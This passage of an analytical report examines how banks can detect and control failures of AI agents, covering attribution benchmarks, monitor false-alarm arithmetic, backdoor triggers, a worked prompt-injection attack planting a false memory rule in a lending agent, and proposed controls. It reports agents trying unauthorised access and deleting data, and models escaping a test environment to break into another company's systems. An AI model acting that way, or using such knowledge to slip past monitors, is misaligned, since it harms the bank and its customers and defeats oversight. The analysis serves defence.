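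However, most of the Who&When runs are short. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, a different team, collected 1,140 natural failures with an average of 156 steps. In the typical run, 48 more steps followed the error that caused the failure, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 did. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small model on labelled failures and tested it on both natural and planted errors. The best results from these studies vary widely:

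| Failed runs | Method | Found the right agent | Found the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, natural errors | Best 2025 methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, natural errors | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When, natural errors | Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA Bench, long runs with natural errors | Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 51.1% | 24.1% |
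| TraceElephant, natural errors | Duan and colleagues | Not measured | 27.1% |
| Who&When Pro, planted errors | Duan and colleagues | 85.1% | 90.9% |

The last row is the least relevant to a bank. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro consists of runs that originally succeeded but failed after an error was inserted. Xu and Gao found that in two of its agent systems, a classifier that judged each step from that step's reasoning alone could identify 95% to 100% of the planted errors. A bank that tested its investigators or software on planted errors could therefore become far too confident in them.

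The 51.1% for long runs is also less impressive than it looks, because always blaming the role most often at fault in each type of task would have been right 40.3% of the time. But the low scores for exact steps are partly due to ambiguity about which step was at fault. Two people labelling the same long run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time.

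People agree much more on shorter, more orderly work. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three annotators reached 0.91 on simulated customer-service tasks that averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on programming tasks that averaged about 120. The bakery's application is more like the customer-service tasks, so a bank's investigators might do better than the results for long runs suggest.

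A bank may not need to identify the exact step where an error occurred. On short logs of about nine steps, the first choice of Duan and colleagues' method was right 37.5% of the time, but its top three choices included the error 77.8% of the time. In the 2025 study, all the methods identified which agent in one team caused the most failures, though they were often wrong about individual runs. If ten loans go bad, a bank may learn that its document-reading agent is to blame without being able to explain any one of them.

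The cause of a failure may also lie outside the agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examines 100 failed runs on tasks that required tools, and attributes 12 of them to something other than the agent's behaviour. Single models have this problem too, since a clerk may enter the wrong turnover into a credit-scoring model. But that model has only one set of inputs to check, while an agent's error may have passed through its documents, memory, tools and other agents.

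### Waiting for the outcome

A bank that cannot recognise a bad decision directly can wait for its outcome. For loans this takes months, and by then an agent that handles 1,000 applications a day may have decided more than 100,000 others. The bank also cannot see whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Suppose a fault raises the default rate from 3% to 4%. Using a standard statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate, the bank would need about 2,000 loans to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The lending agent might approve that many in a few days, so almost all of the delay comes from waiting for borrowers to default. But if the fault affects only food vans, and the bank lends to five of them a week, it would take nearly eight years to make 2,000 loans.

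A bank would wait just as long to see which loans default if a credit-scoring model, rather than an agent, had made the same lending decisions. However, an agent with memory can reuse its decisions before their outcomes are known, so the delay makes its errors more expensive but no harder to detect.

Banks also learn some outcomes quickly. A supplier who hasn't been paid will complain within weeks, and a customer whose money has gone to a stranger may call the same day. Banks may therefore find mistakes by an agent that makes payments sooner than they find errors in a credit score.

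### Checkers that make the same mistake

Many designs use a second language model to check the first, but the checker may accept the first model's error. In one LongRCA Bench run, a team of agents planned a two-night trip, and one agent recorded nightly room prices as if they covered the whole stay. Later agents planned and verified the itinerary, and one correction fixed the budget for food and activities, but the accommodation cost stayed wrong. A lending agent could make the same kind of mistake by recording a quarter's turnover as a month's. A checker that only added up the figures again would miss the error because the figures would still agree.

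The effect on a bank depends on how often both models are wrong together. If each misreads turnover with probability *q*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

*P*(both wrong) = *q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

If *q* is 1% and errors are independent, both models misread the same application about once in 10,000 applications, or once every ten days. If *ρ* is 0.5, this happens about once in 200 applications, or five times a day. If the models also produce the same wrong figure, which is plausible when both read the same bad scan, their agreement looks like confirmation.

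Nobody appears to have measured *ρ* for a bank's agent and its checker. Kurshan and colleagues note that financial firms depend heavily on a few outside suppliers of models, which could make *ρ* high. Xu and Gao asked three models from two companies to find planted errors in runs of a text game. The models found 56% to 59% of them. When the researchers deleted the playing agent's written reasoning, all three models' scores fell by 42 to 46 points. The checkers may not have made the same mistakes, but they all relied on the agent's own account. If that account is misleading, using three checkers instead of one might not help much.

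Training a model specifically to find errors can introduce a new fault. Xu and Gao trained two smaller models on labelled runs of the same game, and both found nearly every error in new runs. But in these runs the written reasoning happened to stop at the planted error. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning after that point, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, because the models had learned to rely on where the text stopped. A bank could make the same mistake if, for example, all its labelled incidents came from one broker.

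However, a checker does not have to be a language model or read the same document. For example, the bank could compare the bakery's turnover with the bakery's tax return. Shared faults can also occur with single models such as credit scores, because validators often test them on data from the same source that developers used to build them. The risk of a shared fault therefore depends on how a bank arranges its checks, and banks that use agents are most exposed when similar models do the work and check it.

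### One agent and many

Tests of one agent can miss effects that arise when many agents act together, as the simulated markets showed, but the same is true of tests of simpler programs such as a stop-loss.

These failures are easier to detect inside one bank, because the bank controls all the agents and can test them together. But the number of combinations makes testing difficult. Twenty agents can form 190 pairs, and a fault might appear only when three or four agents act in a certain order. A bank with 20 separate credit-scoring models would have far less to test, since most of those models would never exchange anything.

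### Rare triggers and false alarms

Two calculations show why a bank can miss a failure even when its tests and monitors work as designed. The first concerns a backdoor with a trigger that is present in one of every 10,000 inputs. If the bank validates the system on 2,000 randomly chosen cases, the chance that the trigger appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

For a 95% chance, the bank would need about 30,000 cases. Running them would cost only £6,600 at the illustrative 110,000 tokens per task and £2 per million tokens used earlier. Checking the answers would cost more, because an underwriter who needs ten minutes per case would take 5,000 hours.

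Even if the trigger appears, validators see just one more wrong decision. A system that is wrong in 1% of cases makes about 20 mistakes in 2,000, and validators have no way to tell that a 21st was caused by an attack. The calculation also assumes that the trigger occurs at random. If an attacker invents a trigger and saves it for later, it will not be in the bank's old applications, so a larger sample of them will not reveal it.

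The same formula applies to a single model. However, a trigger is very hard to hide in a plain logistic regression, because every input has one visible weight. It is easier to hide in a complex fraud model, and easiest in a language model that accepts any text.

The second calculation is about monitoring after deployment. Suppose 2 of the day's 1,000 cases are corrupted. A monitor catches 90% of corrupted cases and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. The share of its alerts that are right is

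(0.9 × 2) / (0.9 × 2 + 0.01 × 998) = 1.8 / 11.78 ≈ 15%

So staff get about 12 alerts a day, ten of them false. They would get the same mix from a credit score with the same monitor. For half the alerts to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.18% of sound cases.

An agent makes this worse if the bank monitors its steps separately. Suppose a monitor with the same error rates checks each of the twelve operations in an application, and its false alarms are independent. It wrongly flags 1 − 0.99¹², or 11.4%, of sound applications. Staff get about 115 alerts a day, and fewer than 2% of them are correct. If each alert takes 27 minutes to investigate, as each run took the experts in 2025, the alerts would take about 52 hours a day, compared with a little over five hours for the single monitor. Checking every step can therefore make a failure harder to find, unless the monitor is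 much more accurate or the bank combines its alerts.

Real monitors may fall short of these assumed rates. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested language models on runs of 20 to 200 steps in programming, computer use and scientific work. Each model either flagged too many correct runs as failures or missed real failures. This is the closest evidence on detecting failures rather than explaining them, but the study included no banking tasks and no single model for comparison.

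### What logs can and cannot do

The strongest argument against the claim that these failures are harder to detect is that an agent leaves a log. When the lending agent misreads £480,000 as £840,000, the log can show which page it read, which figure it sent to the credit model and what the model returned. An investigator can compare the page with the figure in a minute. In an ordinary credit-score deployment, the bank may have stored only the £840,000, with no record of where it came from.

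US banks are building records that investigators can use to reconstruct an incident. The Hindustan Times reports that banks need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it. Banks are also keeping these records where the agents cannot alter them.

Logs can also help with subtle mistakes. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes an agent that mistook a sarcastic comment about a company for praise and recommended buying the shares. A tool that scores how much each sentence influenced the agent scored "Absolute genius" and "Fantastic update" much higher than the sentence that made the sarcasm clear. But someone first had to suspect the recommendation, because nothing in the log labelled it as a mistake.

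A single model can fail as silently as an agent. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts agents with traditional programs, which raise an error at the point of failure. A credit-scoring model is a traditional program in most respects, but if a clerk enters turnover in thousands instead of pounds, the model raises no error and returns a plausible probability, which the bank then acts on.

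However, a log is less of an advantage than it seems. An agent needs one because it might act differently if run again on the same inputs, whereas anyone with the inputs and weights can reproduce a credit score exactly. The log can also be very long. At 12 operations per application and one entry per operation, 1,000 applications a day produce 12,000 entries. Knight Capital's staff overlooked far fewer warnings than that.

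A log also shows what happened before a failure, but not what caused it. An agent that read a note about a broker and then approved a bad loan might have approved it without the note. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that investigators should restore the agent to its exact state before the decision and run it again with only the suspected item changed. If the agent approved the loan in nine of ten runs with the note and in two of ten without it, the note probably mattered. One run of each would prove little, because the agent's choices vary between runs.

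The bank can run this kind of test only if it saved the model version, documents, memory and tool responses, and the supplier may have replaced the model since. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system whose designers rerun failures where possible, changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. When they cannot isolate a cause, they record it as unknown. They want to avoid blaming the model for a broken tool, because retraining the model could then teach it to work around the fault.

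Finally, a log is reliable only if the identities in it are correct. Banks are studying how to detect an agent that has started to use an employee's credentials. Until they can, a log may record a payment correctly but attribute it to the employee instead of the agent.

### The answer for each kind of failure

Data poisoning is probably harder to detect in an agent than in a single model, though much depends on the type of poisoning. An agent accepts free text from many sources, so an attacker can hide a trigger in more places, and a false memory can affect the agent long after it was stored. If the log records which entries the agent read, investigators can trace a poisoned document or memory once they suspect it. They have no such record for a backdoor in a language model's training data, which a bank cannot inspect. For a fraud model with poisoned labels, the bank holds the training data,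 but it may have just as little reason to suspect an attack.

Ordinary model error is harder to explain in an agent than in a single model. The attribution studies support this fairly well, although they used research questions, travel plans and code instead of bank files. It is an open question whether the error is also harder to notice. A bad loan approved by an agent looks much like one approved using a credit score and takes as long to default, while a wrong payment made by an agent may bring a complaint within a day.

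Non-terminating loops are usually easier to detect, contrary to what Goss and colleagues suggest. On a normal day, 1,000 applications use 110,000 tokens each, or 110 million in total. The 500-turn loop described earlier used 250.5 million, which would more than triple the day's total. Even if old text were summarised, the loop would add over 40%. A short loop that repeats a costly action, such as paying the same invoice six times, is an exception because it uses hardly any extra computing.

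A self-reinforcing loop is about as hard to notice in an agent as in a credit score, because in both cases the bank lacks the outcomes that would reveal it. The agent's notes make the loop easier to measure once someone suspects it, but they also speed the loop up.

Market feedback loops are hard to detect from inside any one bank, whether the bank trades with a language model or a ten-line rule. A supervisor that collects data from many firms has a better chance of detecting them.

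## Controls proposed for banks' agents, and the evidence for them

A bank can try to stop a false memory before its agent saves it, before the agent acts on it, or before the losses grow. A false note about a broker would test controls at all three points. Suppose an applicant uploads a bank statement with hidden text that leads the lending agent to save a false rule that the bank has already verified the income of everyone who applies through a certain broker. The agent normally approves 12 of the broker's 20 daily applications. With the false rule in memory, it skips the income check and approves all 20. At an average of £30,000 each, the bank lends £600,000 a day without checking anyone's income.

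EFR gives the most detailed list of controls, but it developed the list through workshops and reports no tests of it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposes 12 more general practices in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Most of the evidence for particular controls comes from experiments on agents outside banking. Where there are no experiments, simple arithmetic can at least show what a control could achieve.

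### Provenance and write limits

EFR would first strip hidden text and instruction-like phrases from documents before the agent reads them. This would remove the hidden text in the bank statement, but not a visible sentence making the same false claim.

The next control applies when the agent writes to memory. EFR proposes labelling every entry with its source and keeping observations separate from entries that can determine decisions. In its example, a fraud agent can write entries that can determine decisions only from trusted, signed sources. Any new rule the agent infers from a tool's output is quarantined until someone validates it. The false rule about the broker would also be quarantined, and a member of staff could ask who had verified all those incomes. If the agent proposed five new rules a day and each took 20 minutes to validate, the work would take less than two hours of staff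 time a day.

The source label has to survive the agent's paraphrasing. The agent worded the rule itself, so a careless system would record the lending agent as the source, and the bank trusts its lending agent. A stricter system would give each note the lowest trust level of anything the agent had read when it wrote the note:

trust(note) = min(trust of every item in *c*ₜ)

where *c*ₜ is the text in front of the model. But the agent reads an applicant's documents in every case, so nearly all its notes would get the lowest level. None of them could then determine a decision. That may be right for a lender, but it removes much of the reason for giving the agent a memory.

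Filtering what an agent stores has some experimental support. The agents tested by Xiong and colleagues did best when they stored only cases that agreed with the known answer. However, that filter needed the right answers, and it removed honest mistakes, not planted rules. A reviewer at a bank would have to judge whether a plausible rule, such as "food vans with falling income tend to fail", is true. Signed sources do not protect against an employee who is authorized to sign.

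### Expiry dates and fresh evidence

EFR also wants memories to expire and banks to reset them periodically. Expiry can fail completely against a self-reinforcing loop. Suppose every entry expires after 20 working days, and the agent writes 20 notes a day saying that the broker's applicants have their income in order. By the time the false rule expires, the agent has written 400 of these notes. Each day after that, the oldest 20 expire and the agent writes 20 more, so the false belief persists.

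The bank can fix this by giving each note the same expiry date as the entry it relied on. All 400 notes then expire with the false rule, though by that time the bank has lent £12 million without an income check. Expiry after five working days would reduce that lending to £3 million, but the agent would also lose useful notes sooner. On average, memory helped the agents that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested.

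Forgetting also conflicts with another EFR proposal, to keep a record of memory updates for reviewers. A bank can do both if it moves expired entries to an archive that the agent cannot read.

Another way to break the loop is to check some decisions against fresh evidence. Suppose half of the broker's applicants have overstated their income, and the bank verifies the income of a random 5% of all applicants. The chance of finding at least one of the false incomes within five working days is

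1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

At 20 minutes each, these 50 checks a day would take nearly 17 hours. Checking only applications where the agent skipped a usual step would take much less time. Verifying five of the broker's 20 applications would take under two hours and have a 98% chance of finding a false income on the first day.

There are always some applicants who exaggerate their income, so an investigator cannot detect the planted rule from one false figure. The investigator also has to look up what the agent read before it skipped the check.

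### Fixed rules for tool calls

A policy engine is ordinary software that sits between an agent and its tools and approves or blocks each call according to fixed conditions. EFR gives the example of an agent with a refund tool. The software blocks any refund that changes the recipient's account or exceeds a set amount, whatever reason the agent gives. For the lending agent, the condition might be

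allow = (loan ≤ £50,000) and (an income check exists for this application) and (the payee is the applicant)

The software looks for the income check in the records of the service that runs these checks. The false rule can lead the agent to skip the check, but it cannot add one to those records, so the software blocks the approval.

The control fails if the software relies on the agent's own report that a condition has been met. If the agent fills in the "income verified" box on the approval form, it will tick it because of the false rule. The condition also doesn't catch the agent misreading £480,000 as £840,000, since both are acceptable values. The rules have to cover every route to the same result. Otherwise, the lending agent could ask the agent that draws up contracts to do something the lending agent's own tools block.

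There is stronger evidence that agents need such rules than that the rules work in banks. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. Patlan and colleagues found that telling agents to ask for confirmation did little against subtle false memories. Fixed limits outside the model reduced the damage in the simulated stock market. But the case for this control depends little on experiments, because software that looks up a record gives the same answer whatever text the agent has read, and a bank can test it like any other program.

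It is hard to think of all the necessary rules and keep them up to date. The FSB's draft warned that even an agent with a minor task may have access to sensitive data, according to FStech's *FSB urges financial institutions to impose strict controls on AI deployment*. A bank's rules therefore have to cover what the agent can access as well as its task. The FSB also notes, in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or prompts. Strict rules also block legitimate exceptions. If a bank has 1,000 applicants a day and 3% have a good reason for lacking a standard income check, staff have to handle 30 extra cases a day.

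### Bounds on turns, time and money

A limit on turns stops an endless loop but doesn't stop the agent from following the false rule, because an agent that skips a check finishes sooner than usual. A limit on the amount lent works better. The agent lends the broker's applicants £360,000 on an average day. A daily limit of £450,000 per broker would stop the agent after 15 loans of £30,000 and reduce the unchecked lending by a quarter.

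A tighter limit would often interrupt honest business. If each honest application independently has a 60% chance of approval, the agent would exceed 15 approvals on about 5% of ordinary days, but it would exceed a limit of 12 approvals, or £360,000, on 42% of them.

Bounds also help limit the bank's computing costs. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026), a catalogue of risks and controls written by members of the Fintech Open Source Foundation, includes a risk called denial of wallet, in which heavy use of a model leads to high bills or makes the supplier restrict the service. FINOS notes that an agent can cause this without an attacker by making too many calls.

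A bank can weaken its limits by applying them separately to each copy of an agent. Ten copies with a limit of £450,000 each could lend the broker's applicants a total of £4.5 million. EFR therefore recommends capping the total for agents whose actions could move markets, and the same reasoning applies to loans.

### Human approval

If an underwriter needed ten minutes to approve each of the lending agent's 1,000 applications, the work would take 167 hours a day. Banks can save most of this time by having people approve rules instead of individual cases. The Asian Banker describes a case from the FSB's draft in which an agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud and the bank's fraud team approves each one before it is used. The agent contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped reduce fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared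 with a year earlier.

This suggests that such an arrangement is workable, but it does not show how much the approvals contributed, because fraud losses can also fall for other reasons. The equivalent for the lending agent would be to have a person approve every new rule in memory, which is how quarantine works.

When people approve individual cases, the bank has to decide which ones to send them. In its final report, published on 15 October 2026, the FSB asks firms to set clear triggers based on risk, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A trigger that sent an underwriter only loans above £40,000 would miss most of the broker's loans, while one that sent every case with a skipped check would catch all 20.

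The underwriter then has to notice the problem:

*P*(stopped) = *P*(the case reaches a person) × *P*(the person notices)

If all 20 cases reached an underwriter who noticed the missing check 60% of the time, eight unchecked loans a day would still go through. An underwriter who saw only the agent's summary, "income in order", might notice none. The tendency to defer to a machine is called automation bias. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey of 230 US banking professionals, 34% chose it as the human factor that most threatened AI safety at their institution, more than chose any other. The survey collected opinions and did not measure how often reviewers miss errors.

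Andrew J. Devin, in *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation*, argues that human oversight may exist only in name, and asks firms to record the basis for each human review. A bank could also test its reviewers by occasionally giving them test files with a missing income check and counting how many they catch.

The FSB's draft warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions before staff knew or could intervene, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. Making the agent wait for a person's approval avoids this problem but causes delays. EFR recommends a time limit after which the request goes to someone else. If the system instead approved requests when the time ran out, an attacker could get a loan approved by waiting until staff were too busy to respond.

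### A second model as reviewer

EFR recommends a separate "guard agent" to review high-impact actions. According to The Asian Banker, the FSB also accepts in its draft that people may need help from another AI agent to monitor the hundreds of steps an agent can take.

Whether this would stop the false rule depends on the information the reviewer is given. A second model that reads the lending agent's memory may well apply the same rule and accept the application without an income check. One given only the application, the lending policy and a list of completed checks can detect that a required check is missing. Giving the reviewer different information is therefore more useful in this case than using a different model.

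However, withholding information can make reviews less accurate. The three models that Xu and Gao tested found far fewer planted errors when they could not see the first agent's written reasoning. A reviewer that could not see the memory would also object when the bank really had verified someone's income the week before. Devin warns that one AI system monitoring another may repeat the other's failures, and wants firms to test such oversight and keep enough evidence to reconstruct it.

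EFR proposes that the system pause, call for help or switch to a restricted mode whenever the guard agent is unavailable. This is safer than letting the lending agent continue alone, but it makes the guard agent another component whose failure can halt the bank's lending.

### Whether to use several suppliers

EFR also recommends using models from several providers, so that one supplier's update is less likely to damage performance. FINOS warns that a bank tied closely to one provider may have nothing to switch to during an outage. But *FIFAI II*, a forum report from the Canadian supervisor OSFI, points out that AI suppliers often depend on other suppliers, and that a failure at any level can spread. The report presents participants' views and is not official guidance. Its example of a single point of failure is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which cost the 500 largest American companies,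 excluding Microsoft, an estimated $5.4 billion.

Both concerns are valid, and the effect of a second supplier depends on how the bank uses it. Suppose each supplier's model is available 99.5% of the time, is wrong in 1% of cases, and has a 2% chance a year of leaking the bank's data. If all these failures are independent, the results are:

| Arrangement | Time without service per year | Wrong decisions that go through | Chance of a leak per year |
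|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 44 hours | 1% | 2% |
| The second takes over when the first is down | 13 minutes | 1% | 4% |
| Both must agree | 87 hours | 0.01% at most | 4% |

In this case, a second supplier can reduce outages or errors, but not both, and it doubles the chance of a leak. The two models disagree in about 2% of cases, so requiring them to agree sends 20 applications a day to a person. A third supplier would reduce both outages and errors if the bank accepted any answer that two of the three models agreed on, but the bank would then pay for three models and have a leak risk of nearly 6%.

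These figures probably overstate the benefit of diversity. Two suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud company and fail at the same time. Their models may also make the same mistakes. Ross and colleagues found no significant difference in the similarity of trading behaviour between models from the same company and models from different companies. FINOS adds that running several versions of a model at once strains a bank's computing resources.

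None of this helps with the false rule, because every supplier's model would read it from the same memory. More generally, model diversity does little to reduce the risk from shared data. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 37% of respondents named external data as the dependency posing the greatest systemic risk to their AI operations, while 21% named model monoculture, or reliance on similar models.

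### Circuit breakers, kill switches and fallbacks

A circuit breaker could detect the false rule by its effect on approvals, if it measures the right group. The bank normally approves about 600 of its 1,000 daily applications, and the false rule raises this to 608. A bank-wide circuit breaker would not detect this increase, because total approvals vary by about 15 from day to day.

A separate circuit breaker for each broker would. If each application has a 60% chance of approval, the chance of approving all 20 on an honest day is

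0.6²⁰ ≈ 0.004%

With 50 brokers of this size, a circuit breaker that trips at 20 approvals out of 20 would cause about one false alarm every two years. Lowering the threshold to 16 would cause two or three a day. Real brokers differ in the quality of their applicants, so the bank would have to set a threshold for each broker. The method is also poor at detecting small attacks, because if an honest broker sends only two applications a day, the agent approves both on 36% of days.

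The tests of halts in the simulated stock market support circuit breakers for sudden failures, but slow failures are harder to catch. In *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, Meghji considers the worst case to be a model that makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months because nobody is measuring them. A kill switch would not help in that case because nobody would know to use it.

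A kill switch disconnects an agent from the systems it can use. Averaged over an eight-hour day, the false rule leads to about £75,000 of unchecked lending an hour, so a four-hour search for someone with the authority to stop the agent would allow about £300,000 more. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that banks must assign this authority before an incident.

If the bank stopped the lending agent, the second agent might still work through a queue of contracts and payments, and the false notes would still be in memory when the bank switched the lending agent back on. A bank needs to hold the pending payments, keep a copy of the memory as evidence, and remove the false notes before restarting the agent. It could also install a switch that turns off only the memory, so the agent could keep working but would check everyone's income again.

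If the bank has to stop the agent completely, someone else has to process 1,000 applications a day. Ten underwriters who each handled 40 would leave 600 unfinished every day, or 3,000 after a working week. The FSB identifies deskilling as a risk of AI, according to DIGIT, so the underwriters might be slower than they were before the bank had an agent. A simpler fallback is to let a fixed rule approve small loans to applicants with good credit scores and have people handle the rest. The bank has to test the fallback in advance, because it may not cope with a full day's applications.

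### The false rule from upload to shutdown

The controls meet the false rule at different points:

| Step | What could stop it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant uploads the statement | A filter for hidden text | The same filter, if the false claim is visible |
| The agent saves the rule | Quarantine of new rules | A label that names the agent as the source |
| The agent retrieves the rule | An expiry date, once it has passed | A model from another supplier |
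| The agent skips the check and approves the loan | A fixed rule that looks for an income check, or a reviewer who does the same | A limit on turns, or a reviewer who trusts the agent's notes |
| The second agent requests the payment | A limit on money, but only in part | An idempotency key, because each loan is a new payment |
| The agent writes 20 matching notes a day | A circuit breaker for each broker, or checks on skipped steps | A bank-wide circuit breaker, or expiry dates that start afresh with each note |
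| Staff stop the agent | A kill switch, for new approvals | The same switch, for payments in the queue and notes in memory |

If the bank could afford only one of these controls, the fixed rule would probably be the best choice against this attack. It costs little per application and works no matter how the false rule got into memory. But it works only because someone decided in advance that every loan needs an income check. If the false rule were instead that a certain broker's cafés always recover from a bad winter, probably no fixed rule would cover it. The bank would then have to rely on quarantine and on checking decisions against fresh evidence.

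Combining controls helps most when they fail for different reasons. If quarantine catches 70% of false rules and the fixed rule covers 95% of the ways to approve a loan, 1.5% of false rules get past both, provided the two fail independently. They might not, because an employee who could both validate new memories and edit the fixed rules could defeat both.

### US banks' measures in November 2026

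Several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their own agents by November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. The main reason was an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The account of the banks' measures relies on unnamed sources, and some details come from only one:

| Measure | State of the work | Unnamed sources |
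|---|---|---|
| Separating agents from critical systems | Under way | Four |
| Restricting agents' credentials and isolating test environments | Under way | Two |
| Limiting how long agents can work | Under way | One |
| Limiting how much work agents can do | Under way | One |
| Kill switches that also identify processes an agent has created | Under review | Four |
| Backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | Being tested | One |

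The sources did not say how many banks had adopted each control, and none of the banks had suffered an incident of this kind. The choice of controls therefore shows what banks were worried about, but not whether the controls work. According to one source, the Hugging Face incident showed that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions, which is the main argument for fixed rules.

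Most of the measures would limit an agent that tried to escape or did too much. Many of them would not stop the false rule, because the lending agent would stay within its permissions and finish its work on time. None of the reported measures covers what an agent may write to its own memory. Some banks may have controls on this, since the sources described only a response to the July incident.

### The claim that 72% of banks lack kill switches

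Respondents to the Wolters Kluwer survey chose which of four areas of AI incident response their institution was least prepared for. About 38% chose regulatory reporting of AI failures and 34% chose kill-switch protocols. Together these make the 72% in an American Banker headline based on the survey, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. But respondents were not asked whether their institutions had either one.

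The share of banks without a kill switch could be higher or lower than 34%. A respondent whose bank had excellent protocols in all four areas still had to name one as the weakest, and someone who chose another area might work at a bank with no kill switch. The 230 respondents were individuals, and Wolters Kluwer does not report how many banks they worked for.

Wolters Kluwer (2026) adds to the confusion caused by the headline when its press release describes the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", which goes beyond the survey question.

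The survey does show that bankers consider these two areas relatively weak. Together they received 72% of the answers, compared with the roughly 50% expected if respondents had chosen among the four at random. To find out how many banks have a working kill switch, a survey would have to ask whether the bank has one, who can use it, and when staff last tested it.

### How the proposals compare

None of the main proposals is legally binding. They also differ in how much they tell a bank to do:

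| Proposal | Who wrote it | Status | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFR, June 2026 | Security specialists at European banks and insurers | Not binding, even on the contributors' own firms | Specific technical controls for six risks of agents |
| FSB, final version October 2026 | An international body of financial authorities | Voluntary | Twelve practices for AI in general, with additions on agents |
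| Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), draft of November 2025 | Singapore's financial supervisor | Proposed guidelines, which would not have the force of law | Expectations for managing AI risk at all financial institutions |
| FINOS, version 3, October 2026 | Members of an open-source foundation | Voluntary | A catalogue of risks and controls, linked to laws and standards |

MAS has direct authority over firms in Singapore, so its guidelines could have more practical effect there than the FSB's practices, even though neither is law.

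The law firm Linklaters expects that supervisors may use the FSB's voluntary practices to judge whether firms meet their existing obligations. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry group, seems to have had a similar concern when it responded to the consultation, asking the FSB not to turn the practices or case studies into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). The FSB kept them voluntary, but firms must still comply with local law.

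EFR and the FSB agree on most points, including that human oversight should depend on the level of risk, and differ mainly in emphasis. EFR wants banks to use several model providers, while the FSB asks firms to manage the risks from each outside supplier, including risks further down the supply chain. A bank can follow both if it first decides whether it needs a second provider to prevent outages or to catch errors.

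Sources disagree more sharply over whether to treat agents like employees. In its June draft, the FSB told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". It dropped this from the final version and warned instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, according to CNA. A month later, one of the Hindustan Times's sources said that US banks were treating agents more like employees, with defined credentials and limits. The comparison works for permissions, since a bank should know what each agent and each clerk can access, but it works badly for judgement. A clerk who read that the bank had verified all of a broker's customers might find this odd and ask a colleague, whereas a bank cannot count on its agent to do so.

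In its draft, the FSB also told firms to consider whether traditional AI could do the job instead of an agent, according to FStech. For small-business loans, a bank could use a language model only to read the documents and have an ordinary program call the credit and fraud models in a fixed order. This design would be less flexible, and the model could still misread a bakery's turnover. But it would have no memory where someone could plant a false rule, and no agent that could skip the income check.
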